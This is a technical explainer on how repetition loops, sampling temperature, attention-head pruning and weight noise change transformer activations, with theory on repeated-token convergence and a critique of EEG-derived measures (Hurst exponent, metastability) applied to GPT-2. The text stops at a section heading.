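# Effects of repetition, sampling noise and weight perturbation on transformer internal dynamics

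## How prompts, sampling and weights reach a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. The common design, the transformer, generates text one piece at a time. The network computes the probabilities, a sampling program picks a piece and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer text. Each run produces many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Anyone with the model's weights can save the activations at every step. The result resembles a brain recording, with many channels and one value per channel for each new piece of text.

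Recordings of a model's activations vary with the conditions under which it generates text. A model halfway through a mathematical proof has different activations from one that has printed the same word two hundred times, and the activations change again if someone makes the sampling more random, removes parts of the network or adds noise to its weights. All of these also change the text, and activations depend on the text, so a difference between two recordings may only reflect a difference between the texts. Whether it can reflect anything else depends on where each change enters the network.

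### From tokens to logits

A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. In GPT-2-medium, which has 345 million parameters, each vector has 1,024 numbers and passes through 24 layers, or blocks.

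Every block contains an attention part and a feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), and both add their output to the vector that came in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier blocks added. The hidden state h(l, t) is this total for the token at position t after block l.

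The attention part consists of heads, 16 per block in GPT-2-medium. Leaving aside a normalisation step, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position t as

Σ (over all j ≤ t) a(t, j) · h(l−1, j) · W

Here W is a matrix of trained weights, and the attention weights a(t, j) are positive numbers that add up to 1. The head computes them from the vectors at the positions up to t, so they vary with the text. The sum stops at t, so no position receives anything from text that comes after it. Researchers call this causal attention, and most of the argument about layers depends on it. The MLP works on a single position at a time, so information moves between tokens only through attention. Elhage and colleagues also stress that heads are additive. Removing one head from a block deletes one term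 from a sum and leaves the other fifteen terms of that block unchanged.

Induction heads matter especially for repetition. Elhage and colleagues found and named them in attention-only toy transformers. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, state the rule as [..., A, B, ..., A] → B, meaning that if A has occurred before with B after it, a new A raises the score of B. The mechanism needs two attention layers. A head in the first layer copies information about the previous token into each position, so the position of B holds information about A. A head in the second layer can then match the new A against that information and copy B forward. A single layer cannot do this because the position of B and the new A initially have no information in common. Once a text has begun to repeat itself, the rule applies at every token.

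After the last block, the model multiplies the hidden state at the newest position by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. Only the newest position has access to the whole context, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, so it is also the natural position to record.

### Choosing the next token

A function called the softmax turns logits into probabilities. With a temperature T, the probability of token i is

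pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The sum of two odd numbers is" and, to keep the arithmetic short, the vocabulary has only three tokens: "even" with logit 3, "always" with logit 2 and "green" with logit 0. At T = 2.5 the divided logits are 1.2, 0.8 and 0. Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.23 and 1, which add up to 6.55, so "even" gets 3.32 / 6.55, or about 51%. The same steps at two lower temperatures give the other columns.

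| Token | Logit | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | 3 | 79.8% | 70.5% | 50.7% |
| always | 2 | 19.1% | 25.9% | 34.0% |
| green | 0 | 1.1% | 3.5% | 15.3% |

The three temperatures come from *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, in which Ugail and Howard (2026) ran GPT-2-medium at 0.7 on instructions to repeat a phrase, at 1 on reasoning prompts, and at 2.5 to produce deliberately noisy text.

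Temperature changes the ratios between token probabilities but never the ranking of the tokens. The token "even" is 4.2 times as likely as "always" at T = 0.7 but only 1.5 times as likely at T = 2.5. As T falls towards zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1. Always choosing the top token is called greedy decoding.

Unlikely tokens matter far more with a real vocabulary than in the toy case. A token ten logits below the top one has about 0.00005 times the top token's probability at T = 1, and 0.018 times at T = 2.5. A thousand such tokens together have about 5% of the top token's probability at T = 1, but eighteen times its probability at T = 2.5. This is why most software combines temperature with truncation sampling, which discards the tail before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities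 add up to at least p. In the example, a cutoff at k = 200 would reduce the ratio at T = 2.5 from eighteen to less than four, so a temperature reported without its cutoff is a poor guide to how random the text was.

### Two directions of change

Activations change along two axes, which Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call vertical and horizontal. A vertical trajectory follows one token up through the layers during a single forward pass (one run of the network from embeddings to logits). A horizontal trajectory stays at one layer and follows the newest token from each generation step to the next. This is the activation time series, and its time is measured in tokens, which have no natural conversion into seconds.

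The vertical sequence of activations, from layer to layer, and the horizontal one, from token to token, are easy to confuse because both are lists of vectors of the same length, but very different processes produce them. Each vertical step applies a new function, since every layer has its own weights, while each horizontal step reruns the same network on a text that is one token longer. Jaca and colleagues describe the horizontal step as a deterministic map from one window of hidden states to the next. This description fits greedy decoding, but ordinary sampling adds a random draw at every step, so two runs of an unmodified model from the same prompt will normally diverge.

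### Where the five manipulations enter

Researchers have compared five generation conditions, or regimes. The first is a structured reasoning prompt, such as a request for a proof or a plan, which changes the tokens at the start of the context. The second is a loop, in which the text repeats the same token sequence with a fixed period and fills the context with copies. An instruction to repeat can cause a loop, and so can the model's own output when it gets stuck. The third is high temperature, which acts on the logits after the last block has finished. It therefore cannot alter the forward pass that produced those logits, only the choice of token, which then affects later passes.

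The remaining two change the network. Head pruning removes the output of chosen attention heads. Weight noise adds random numbers to the weight matrices, usually in proportion to the spread of each matrix's values. Ugail and Howard used a tenth of each matrix's standard deviation. An altered block computes a different function of its input, which changes the input to every later block. Later components sometimes compensate for part of a removed head's effect, which is called self-repair.

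What about the blocks before the altered one? Take the layers in order. The state h(0, t) is the embedding of token t, plus in GPT-2 a vector for its position, so it depends on the text and on nothing that happens higher up. Block 1 computes h(1, t) from h(0, 1), ..., h(0, t) and its own weights. Block 2 does the same with the states that block 1 has produced, and so on. After l rounds,

h(l, t) = a function of the first t tokens and of the weights up to block l

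This function does not include temperature, the weights of any block above l, or later tokens. Two runs with the same text so far and the same blocks up to l therefore have identical hidden states in those blocks, even if they used different sampling temperatures or an experimenter changed the blocks above. Later tokens cannot change a state once the model has computed it. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) derives the key-value cache, the standard shortcut in text generation, from this property. The software stores two projections of each past state, the keys and values that attention uses, and never recomputes them.

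Suppose an experimenter prunes attention heads in the top four of a model's 24 blocks and records activations at block 10, one of the layers Ugail and Howard recorded under this kind of edit. While the model processes the prompt, the activations at block 10 are identical to the intact model's. In the top blocks, the missing heads change the residual stream, which shifts the logits slightly, and at, say, the seventh step the sampler picks a different word. From then on the activations at block 10 also differ, but only because the input now contains a different word. The intact model would produce the same activations at block 10 if given the same text.

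A change of this sort is an effect through the text, because it arises only when the model generates different tokens. An effect through the computation remains even when the text is the same. Prompts, loops and temperature can produce only effects through the text. Pruning and weight noise can produce both kinds, but below the lowest altered block they produce only effects through the text. At the altered blocks, a recording made while the model generates its own text mixes the two.

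In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove a near-converse of this rule. For a standard decoder-only transformer with random initial weights and ordinary gradient training, two different texts give different hidden states at the last token with probability one. The proof treats the hidden state as a smooth function of the weights. It shows that the weights for which two texts give exactly the same state form a set of zero volume, and that training does not move the model into that set. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding a match, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the input text, token by token, from the hidden states of a single layer. The theorem concerns exact equality in ideal arithmetic and does not establish how large the differences are. Still, it implies that if two regimes produce different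 texts, their activations will differ, so the common finding that they differ is not by itself evidence that the computation has changed.

### Holding the text fixed

Teacher forcing separates the two kinds of effect. The experimenter supplies a finished text, rather than letting the model choose its tokens, and records the activations as the model processes it. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes the procedure as joining the query to a given answer and running one forward pass over both. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) calls the same operation prefilling, and every chatbot uses it to process a user's prompt before generating a reply. Because attention is causal, the single pass gives each position the state it would have had if the model had produced the text one token at a time.

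The direct effects of pruning and noise on a model's computation can be tested by running the same text through the intact and altered models and comparing their activations at each position. Because the text is the same, any difference comes from the altered computation. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a study of models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words, uses teacher forcing for a similar reason, to separate the spread of an intervention from the variability of sampled output. Temperature doesn't need this test because it has no effect when the text is given and nothing is sampled. Running a text written at T = 2.5 through the same model again reproduces the activations of the original run.

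A study that varies prompts has to specify which text stays fixed. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had a model generate a response once, then ran that response through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as cautious. A hash of the token IDs confirmed that the responses were identical, so the remaining difference in the residual stream came from the system prompts. This design separates the influence of the instructions from the influence of what the model went on to write, which a study of reasoning prompts needs to do. Both influences still reach the activations through text.

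The key-value cache can spoil such a test because it retains the effects of an intervention after the intervention ends. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) added a vector associated with good or bad feelings to the residual stream while a model wrote about one of two meaningless "zones", then removed the vector and measured which zone the model favoured. When they reprocessed the transcript from scratch without the vector, the words alone still shifted the choice in proportion to the dose, but the shift was larger when they kept the original cache. In a second design, the model wrote everything without the vector, and they applied it only while building the cache. The extra effect was about the same size, and it was robust in five of the seven models they tested. Random vectors of equal length had much less effect. Berg and Kaiser did not change the weights,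 but the same problem arises when a layer's weights are altered, because the keys and values it computed still reflect the alteration after the weights are restored. Testing how an intact model processes a pruned model's text therefore requires rebuilding the cache from the first token.

Computations that are identical in exact arithmetic can give different results on a computer, because rounding can make (a + b) + c differ from a + (b + c). The order of addition depends on the hardware and on how many requests the machine handles together. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the same prompt at temperature zero can produce different text when run alone than when run in a batch, because a difference in the last digit is enough to swap two nearly tied tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy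 decoding across twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and found that results varied in 16-bit formats but hardly at all in 32-bit. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) covers the case closest to teacher forcing and reports that, in 16-bit arithmetic, runs with and without the cache produced different token sequences.

Activations recorded during generation can differ slightly from those recorded in a later teacher-forced pass over the whole text, even in an unmodified model, because generation ordinarily uses a cache and a teacher-forced pass need not. It is safer to compare two conditions by running the text through a teacher-forced pass in each, with the same software, batch size and precision, preferably 32-bit. Running one text through the unmodified model both step by step and all at once shows how much of any remaining difference comes from rounding.

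## What theory predicts about loops, repeated tokens and noise

### Why greedy decoding must end in a cycle

Under greedy decoding, the text so far determines the next token. A transformer also has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once, and software that generates past this limit usually drops the oldest token each time it adds a new one. Pakniyat (2026) proves in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* that with greedy decoding and this sliding window, every text must end in a cycle.

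The proof treats the text in the window as the state of a machine. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of C tokens, there are V + V² + ... + V^C possible states, an enormous but finite number. After more steps than there are states, some state must have occurred twice. Because the weights never change, the same text follows both occurrences, and the output repeats from then on. The proof assumes a fixed rule for breaking ties and reproducible arithmetic, which real hardware does not always provide. It also ignores the end-of-text token that normally stops generation.

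GPT-2 has V = 50,257 and C = 1,024, so the largest term in the sum is 50,257^1,024, or about 10^4,814. The theorem guarantees a cycle within roughly that many steps, but real models can start looping within a few hundred tokens.

The theorem does not cover a loop that starts this early. Until the window is full, each step makes the text one token longer, so no state can occur twice. A model that has printed the same sentence forty times is therefore in a new state, and it will print the sentence again only if it responds to forty copies much as it did to thirty-nine. That does not follow from counting states. If the top token were effectively random for each new state, the first repeated state would typically arrive after about the square root of the number of states, or 10^2,407 steps. Early loops must therefore come from something in the trained weights. Induction heads are an obvious candidate,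 because they promote whatever followed the last occurrence of the current token.

### How long a loop lasts under sampling

At temperatures above zero, the same states form a Markov chain, a process in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. The softmax gives every token some probability, so a model that samples from its full vocabulary will eventually leave any loop, and how soon it does depends on the logits.

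Suppose only two options exist at each step, a token that continues the loop and a token that leaves it, and the logit of the continuing token is higher by g. The softmax then gives

P(leave) = 1 / (1 + exp(g/T))

If g stays the same at every step, the wait for an event with probability p averages 1/p steps. The expected run, counting the token that finally leaves, is therefore

expected run = 1 + exp(g/T)

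| Logit gap g | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 304 tokens | 56 tokens | 6 tokens |
| 6 | 5,280 tokens | 404 tokens | 12 tokens |
| 8 | about 92,000 tokens | about 2,980 tokens | 26 tokens |

Because the gap and the temperature are both in the exponent, modest changes in either have large effects. With a gap of 8, a loop at T = 0.7 would last about ninety times the length of GPT-2's context window, while at T = 2.5 it would end after a sentence or so.

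Considering only two options greatly lengthens the predicted run, because a real vocabulary has thousands of tokens that would end the loop. If m such tokens all have logits g below that of the continuing token, the expected run is 1 + exp(g/T)/m tokens. With m = 1,000 and g = 8, the expected run is 93 tokens at T = 0.7, 4 at T = 1 and barely more than one at T = 2.5. Truncation sampling can lengthen runs, and it makes the loop permanent if it discards every token that would end it.

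A loop that repeats a phrase has a different gap at each token, and the smallest gap largely determines when the loop ends. If a ten-token phrase has a gap of 12 at nine positions and a gap of 4 at the tenth, the chance of leaving the loop in one pass at T = 1 is about 1.8%, nearly all of it at the tenth token. Even after leaving, the model may fall back into the pattern a few tokens later, because the context is still full of copies of the phrase.

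The most doubtful assumption is that the gap g is constant. Each new copy gives the induction heads more to match, so g could well grow during a loop. Whether it eventually settles depends on how attention behaves with a very large number of copies.

### Attention over copies of one token

Consider a single head in the first layer, and leave out positional information for the moment. The text has a prefix, such as an instruction, followed by n copies of one token. The head gives each position a score, exponentiates it and divides by the total. Let A be the sum of the exponentiated scores of the whole prefix and b that of a single copy. The prefix then receives a share of the attention equal to

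A / (A + nb)

and the copies, which all contribute the same vector v, receive the rest. As n grows, the output approaches v. One more copy lowers the prefix's share by Ab / ((A + nb)(A + (n+1)b)), which falls off roughly as 1/n².

If A = 50 and b = 1, as for a fifty-token prefix in which every token scores the same as a copy, the prefix has half the attention after 50 copies, and the next copy removes half a percentage point. After 500 copies the prefix's share is 9.1%, and the next copy removes 0.016 points. After 5,000 the share is 1.0%, and the next copy removes 0.0002 points. The later copies therefore enter the second layer as nearly identical vectors. The early copies still differ, but they make up a shrinking fraction of the total, so the same argument applies at each later layer. The MLP and normalisation steps preserve this similarity because they are continuous functions, which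 map nearly equal inputs to nearly equal outputs.

*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the last token of a text is repeated once more, the final hidden states of the original and extended texts become arbitrarily close as the text gets longer. The paper tested Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, on sequences of ones that differed by a single extra digit. At a length of about 50, the difference in the last layer was close to the limit of machine precision. Varying the digits delayed this convergence, and in a copying task, adding commas after every third digit kept the states well apart.

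Their proof assumes that the influence of position fades to zero with distance, and they show why some such assumption is necessary. Suppose attention scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 along the text and one extra token shifts the pattern to 0, 1, 0, 1. The distance between the two sets of attention weights then stays at about 0.92, out of a maximum of 2, however long the text grows.

This counterexample is less of a problem for a long run of one token than it might seem. Many current models use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors that determine the attention scores by an angle that depends on position, but leaves the vectors that a head copies forward unrotated. If every copy of the token contributes the same vector, moving attention between copies changes nothing, and only the share that goes to the prefix matters. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*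 (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) uses this to replace the fading assumption with the weaker assumption that positional encoding affects only the scores and that its effect is bounded. The state of the last copy then converges to the state that the token would have if it were the entire text. The paper tests this in the first attention layer of LLaMA-2 with four words, each repeated 500 times after a short prefix, and the output did approach that of the word alone. The test covers only that layer, where convergence is easiest.

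If the hidden state converges, so do the logits, and the constant gap in the loop-length formula becomes a fair approximation late in a run. But the gap can converge to a negative value, because the logits approach those the model produces after a single "poem" with no earlier context, where it is unlikely to predict "poem" again. In that case, greedy decoding must eventually stop repeating the word, provided the context window is long enough. The theorem therefore predicts that activations stop changing during a long run, but not whether the run continues.

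If a text is one repeated token with no prefix, and position affects only the attention scores, then attention always averages identical vectors. The hidden state at the last token is therefore exactly the same for "a" and "a a a" in every layer. This means that the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different texts almost surely have different states cannot extend to such models on these inputs. Many models place a special start token before every text, and the states are then no longer exactly equal. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports a similar but approximate effect in Qwen3-4B, which uses rotary encoding, and BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, a penalty on attention scores that grows with distance. When the input was a repeated token, the lengths and variances of the hidden states became nearly uniform across positions. The argument above predicts this result, but it is weaker evidence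 than equal vectors would be, because different vectors can have the same length.

GPT-2, by contrast, adds a learned position vector to each embedding, so copies of a token differ from the start, and the vectors that attention heads copy forward include that difference. Neither convergence theorem covers this design. In ordinary text, many models give the first token a disproportionate share of attention. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that when the whole input is one repeated token, this preference disappears in Mistral-7B and two LLaMA models, which use rotary encoding, but persists in GPT-2 because of its position vectors. Ugail and Howard compared regimes on GPT-2-medium, so the theory doesn't guarantee that activations in their loops become constant.

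Rounding can turn gradual convergence into exact equality. Suppose a program adds up attention contributions one at a time in a format with eight significant bits. Once the total reaches 256, adding 1 gives 257, which the format cannot hold, so the result rounds back to 256. Further copies of the repeated token then don't change the total. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, follow this effect through the layers and show that, after a long enough run, another copy leaves the logits exactly unchanged. A model that has to copy a long string of one letter and then stop will therefore either make a mistake during the copy or keep printing the letter afterward until its context window runs out.

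But the guarantee is loose. For a 24-layer model with 16-bit numbers and no positional encoding, the formula gives a threshold of 24 × 2^16, or about 1.6 million tokens. This explains a loop in GPT-2 no better than the finite-state bound does. The proof also requires strict left-to-right addition. It covers models without positional encoding and some versions of ALiBi, but not rotary encoding.

The failures also appear in experiments. Guo and colleagues trained small models to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters. Near that length, six-layer models with rotary encoding copied 97% of random strings perfectly, but only 26% of strings made of a single letter, with large differences between training runs. A two-layer model that rotated the copied vectors by position, and gave the attention scores no positional information, copied every string correctly. Attention itself can therefore keep count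 of identical tokens, and the failures seem to come from how standard designs handle position.

All these results concern runs of a single token. For a loop that repeats a phrase, the natural guess is that the activations settle into a cycle with the same period as the text, with one hidden state for each token of the phrase. None of the theorems above proves this, and the alternating example of Barbero and colleagues suggests that a proof would need to handle position carefully.

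### Tokens as particles on a sphere

A separate line of mathematics follows the layers instead of the generation steps. It treats the tokens of one text as particles and depth as time. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) analyses attention with the same weights in every layer and proves that the particles gather around limiting shapes. The type of shape depends on the eigenvalues of the value matrix, which corresponds to W in the formula for an attention head.

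*A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), by the same group, presents the simplest version. This version sets all the weight matrices to the identity and normalises every token vector to length 1, so the particles move on a sphere. Each particle moves towards a weighted average of all the particles, with weights proportional to exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩). Here ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ is the cosine of the angle between particles i and j, and β controls how strongly attention favours the nearest particles.

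Two particles are enough to see what happens. Let s be the cosine of the angle between them and w the weight each gives to the other. The equations of motion reduce to

ds/dt = 2w(1 − s²)

The right-hand side is positive unless s is 1 or −1, so two particles draw together unless they start at exactly opposite points, which has probability zero for a random start. Many particles also converge to a single point, but this can take a very long time. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, reviews proofs that the tokens first form several metastable clusters, which can persist through many layers before they merge. The choice of normalisation changes how fast the tokens draw together.

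Under causal attention, later tokens don't change earlier states, so the activation time series at block l is the list of particle positions at that depth. If the particles cluster with depth, the series should vary less across tokens in later blocks, whatever the text.

Random weights complicate the picture. Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, give every layer its own random value matrix with entries that average zero, as in a network before training. They prove that two tokens then have only two possible fates as depth goes to infinity. They end at the same point or at opposite points of the sphere. The same point always has a positive probability, and opposite points have one exactly when

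d − 2 < cosh(2β)

where d is the dimension of the vectors. For d = 4 this requires β above about 0.66, and for d = 1,024, the width of GPT-2-medium, β above about 3.8.

Two opposite tokens can stay opposite because their attention outputs are also opposite, and each layer multiplies both outputs by the same random matrix. Whether a nearly opposite pair converges to exactly opposite points depends on how sharply each token attends to itself, and hence on β. Fedorov and colleagues simulated 40,000 pairs for each setting in dimensions 4 to 10 and found a sharp change near the predicted boundary. Simulations with more than two tokens also produced opposite pairs, though no proof covers that case yet.

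1/β is the temperature of the softmax that divides a head's attention among positions. Raising the sampling temperature T from 0.7 to 2.5 does not change β, so this result does not predict the effects of sampling at high temperature.

A second result in the same paper is closer to adding noise to existing weights. It starts with the identity matrix in every layer and adds a random multiple of the identity with strength ε, using a simplified attention without the normalising denominator. Two tokens merge if ε² < 2exp(−β) and end at opposite points if ε² > 2exp(−β). The critical strength is 0.86 at β = 1 and 0.19 at β = 4, so the outcome is more sensitive to noise when attention is sharper. Noise in the weights can therefore change where tokens end up as well as perturb their paths. These thresholds can't be assumed to hold for GPT-2, where the weights and the noise are quite different.

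### What carries over to trained models

Trained transformers break most of the assumptions of the particle models. Their weights differ from layer to layer and are neither the identity nor independent random draws. They have a finite number of layers (24 in GPT-2-medium), whereas the theorems describe the limit of infinite depth. Their tokens cannot attend to later tokens, whereas in the basic model every token attends to the whole sequence. GPT-2 normalises the input to each attention and MLP part but lets the residual stream grow, so its hidden states do not stay on a sphere. The theory also omits the MLPs, which, as Pakniyat notes, hold over two-thirds of the parameters outside the embeddings. An MLP can push nearby vectors apart, which would break up a cluster.

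*Part 1: Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested the theory on GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT, which applies a single block repeatedly. On ordinary prompts, the share of token pairs with a cosine above 0.9 reached 87 to 97% in GPT-2-small but stayed between about 1 and 16% in the two largest GPT-2 models. Untrained models collapsed faster. GPT-2-large with random weights levelled off around 75%, well above the trained version, and untrained ALBERT reached 100% by about the third layer. The theory also predicts that an energy, the sum of exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) over all pairs, can only rise with depth, but this prediction failed in the trained models. High cosines don't necessarily indicate clusters, since they also appear when all tokens share one large component without forming separate groups. Still, the contrast between trained and untrained weights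 suggests that training works against the collapse, and that the theorems describe untrained networks better than trained ones.

The repeated-token argument is much more robust, because it assumes nothing about the weights except that they are fixed and finite. It holds for models with MLPs, any number of heads and any amount of training. By the same reasoning, it holds after pruning or adding noise to the weights, as long as the positional encoding meets the conditions. A pruned or noised model should also settle during a long run of one token, though at a different point from the intact model.

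Altered weights affect loops under sampling by changing the gap g. If noise lowered g from 8 to 6, the expected run at T = 1 in the two-option case would drop from about 2,980 tokens to 404, and the recorded series would vary much more, mainly because the text had changed. The theory above does not predict the size of such a shift, which depends on how strongly trained layers amplify a small disturbance. Researchers have to measure this amplification, for instance from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a layer's output with respect to its input.

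## Measures borrowed from brain recordings

Each recording from GPT-2-medium contains 32,768 numbers (128 channels over 256 tokens). To compare regimes, Ugail and Howard reduced each recording to two measures from research on brain signals. The Hurst exponent H describes how strongly a channel's fluctuations persist over longer spans, and metastability M describes how much the alignment among channels varies over time. One aim of the brain research is to tell waking from sleep and anaesthesia using only a signal such as the electroencephalogram (EEG), the voltage between electrodes on the scalp.

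### Long-range correlation in waking, sleep and anaesthesia

EEG contains rhythms, such as the alpha rhythm at 8 to 13 cycles per second, whose strength rises and falls. In *Detrended Fluctuation Analysis*, Hardstone, Poil and colleagues (2012) review evidence that these changes in strength are correlated over long periods. In ten people who rested for 20 minutes, the strength of the alpha rhythm and of the faster beta rhythm stayed correlated over spans of 5 to 300 seconds, more so than in filtered random noise. A twin study of 368 people attributed about 60% of the individual differences in these correlations to genes, which would be unlikely if the correlations were a recording artefact.

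The link to consciousness is much less consistent. Tenti, Pallares Di Nunzio and colleagues (2025), in *Multiscale intracranial EEG dynamics across sleep–wake states*, used electrodes inside the skull and found more persistent fluctuations in N2 and N3, two stages of non-dreaming sleep, than in waking or in REM sleep, when people dream most vividly. *Decline of long-range temporal correlations in the human brain during sustained wakefulness* found that fluctuations became less persistent when people went without sleep. *A scoping review for building a criticality-based conceptual framework of altered states* describes an experiment in which 16 volunteers given the anaesthetic propofol had a brief rise in long-range dependence around the moment they stopped responding, followed by an abrupt collapse. The review also reports contradictory results from anaesthetised animals. *Timescales of Intrinsic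 BOLD Signal Dynamics and Functional Connectivity* used brain scans and found that, compared with waking, fluctuations lasted longer under light sedation and shorter under deep anaesthesia.

Persistence can therefore be either higher or lower during unconsciousness than during waking. A score that peaks at the waking value and falls off on both sides would fit this pattern, but using it requires knowing the waking value for that signal.

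### An index tested mostly on synthetic EEG

The GPT-2 measure is based on Ψ, an index for brains that Ugail and Howard (2025) proposed in *Quantifying the Dynamics of Consciousness Using Hierarchical Integration, Organised Complexity and Metastability*. Ψ combines H and M with a third component, D, which measures the coupling between slow and fast rhythms. Most of the tests used simulated EEG, with thirty runs for each of nine states, including waking, anaesthesia and seizure. Ψ separated the conscious from the non-conscious states without overlap.

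Ugail and Howard designed the simulated waking state to have strong metastability and the anaesthetised state to have little, so this success shows only that the formulas recover properties built into the simulation. They also chose the weights of the three components to separate the high-consciousness states from the low ones as well as possible. The only real EEG came from two channels on one healthy sleeper during one night, with fifteen 12-second excerpts each from waking, N2 and REM sleep. Waking had the highest Ψ and N2 the lowest.

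Ugail and Howard (July 2026) reported a stronger test in *A three-component dynamical index of consciousness-related neural organisation*. They analysed two-channel recordings from 30 sleepers, using weights that they describe as fixed in advance. Every sleeper's average Ψ was higher in waking than in either sleep stage. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen waking average exceeds a randomly chosen sleep average, where 0.5 is chance. Spectral slope, an older measure, is how quickly a signal's power falls with frequency.

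| Measure | Waking against N2 | Waking against REM |
|---|---|---|
| H, after tuning | 0.907 | 0.976 |
| D | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| M | 0.599 | 0.617 |
| Ψ | 0.973 | 0.996 |
| Spectral slope | 1.000 | 0.993 |

H's high score is partly circular, as Ugail and Howard acknowledge, because they centred its tuning on each person's own waking median. M hardly beat chance, although two channels are a poor test of alignment across a whole brain. D did well without that calibration, but the GPT-2 study left it out because 256 tokens were too few to estimate it reliably. The index used on language models therefore consists of H, which needs calibration, and M, which has the weakest support from real EEG.

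### Detrended fluctuation analysis

H comes from detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA). For one channel, the procedure is:

1. Subtract the channel's mean and add up the values one by one. The running total is called the profile.
2. Cut the profile into windows of s tokens.
3. Fit a straight line to the profile in each window and compute the root-mean-square distance between the profile and the line. Removing the line keeps slow drifts from passing for correlation.
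4. Average this distance over all the windows to get F(s).
5. Repeat with other window lengths and plot log F(s) against log s. The slope of the best-fitting line is the exponent.

If the values are uncorrelated, the profile is a random walk, whose typical distance from its start grows with the square root of the number of steps. The slope is then 0.5, and doubling the window multiplies F by 1.41. A slope of 0.75 means that high values tend to follow high values, so the profile moves further from its start and doubling the window multiplies F by 1.68. A slope below 0.5 means that high values tend to be followed by low ones. If the slope is above 1, the series is non-stationary, and Hardstone and colleagues subtract 1 from the slope to get the Hurst exponent.

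In the GPT-2 study, Ugail and Howard used windows of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens. Such short windows bias the result. For uncorrelated values with variance 1, the expected squared fluctuation is (s² − 4) / (15s), which gives these values after taking the root:

| Window s | Windows in 256 tokens | F(s) for uncorrelated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.447 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.707 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.025 |
| 32 | 8 | 1.458 |

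The slope is 0.66 between the two shortest windows and 0.51 between the two longest. A line through all four points has a slope of about 0.56, so pure noise looks mildly persistent. Hardstone and colleagues also warn that estimates become noisier once a window exceeds a tenth of the series, or about 26 tokens here. Keeping only the window lengths that avoid both problems would leave almost nothing to fit. According to Nolte, Aburidi and Engel (2019), in *Robust calculation of slopes in detrended fluctuation analysis*, the classical method gives unstable slopes unless the line covers a wide range of window lengths. The range here, 4 to 32 tokens, is only a factor of eight.

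The effect of a loop on H depends on the loop's length. In a loop of two tokens, a channel might alternate between 1 and −1. Its profile then alternates between 1 and 0, so F(s) is close to 0.5 for every window and the slope, H, is only about 0.05. But a loop that repeats a fifty-token paragraph doesn't complete a cycle within a 32-token window, so its H depends on the fluctuations inside the paragraph and may be the same as for text that doesn't repeat.

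### The tuning of H

Ugail and Howard average the exponents of all 128 channels and convert the average into a score between 0 and 1:

H_eff = exp(−(H − 0.7)² / (2 × 0.15²))

An average exponent of 0.7 scores 1, an average of 0.55 or 0.85 scores 0.61, and 0.5 or 0.9 scores 0.41. Because of the window bias, uncorrelated noise would score about 0.67 instead of 0.41. Averaging before tuning can also hide large differences between channels. If half the channels had an exponent of 0.4 and the other half 1.0, the recording would score 1, although each channel alone would score 0.14.

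Ugail and Howard describe the optimum of 0.7 and the width of 0.15 as heuristic choices based on values reported for waking EEG. Hardstone and colleagues show an alpha rhythm with an exponent of 0.71, but they computed it from changes in the rhythm's strength, over windows of 2 to 90 seconds. The GPT-2 study applies DFA directly to the hidden-state values.

The same group's brain papers give waking values different from 0.7. The scores in the December 2025 paper imply an optimum near 0.36 for synthetic EEG, and the journal version uses 0.35 for synthetic data and reports a typical waking exponent of about 1.07 for real EEG. With the GPT-2 settings, simulated anaesthesia (0.807) would score 0.78, while the simulated waking state (0.386) would score 0.11 and real waking EEG would score 0.05. The value 0.7 could still be right for a language model, since the exponent depends on the signal and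 the windows, but these results remove the reason for treating it as the value of a healthy or wakeful system.

### From filtered channels to M

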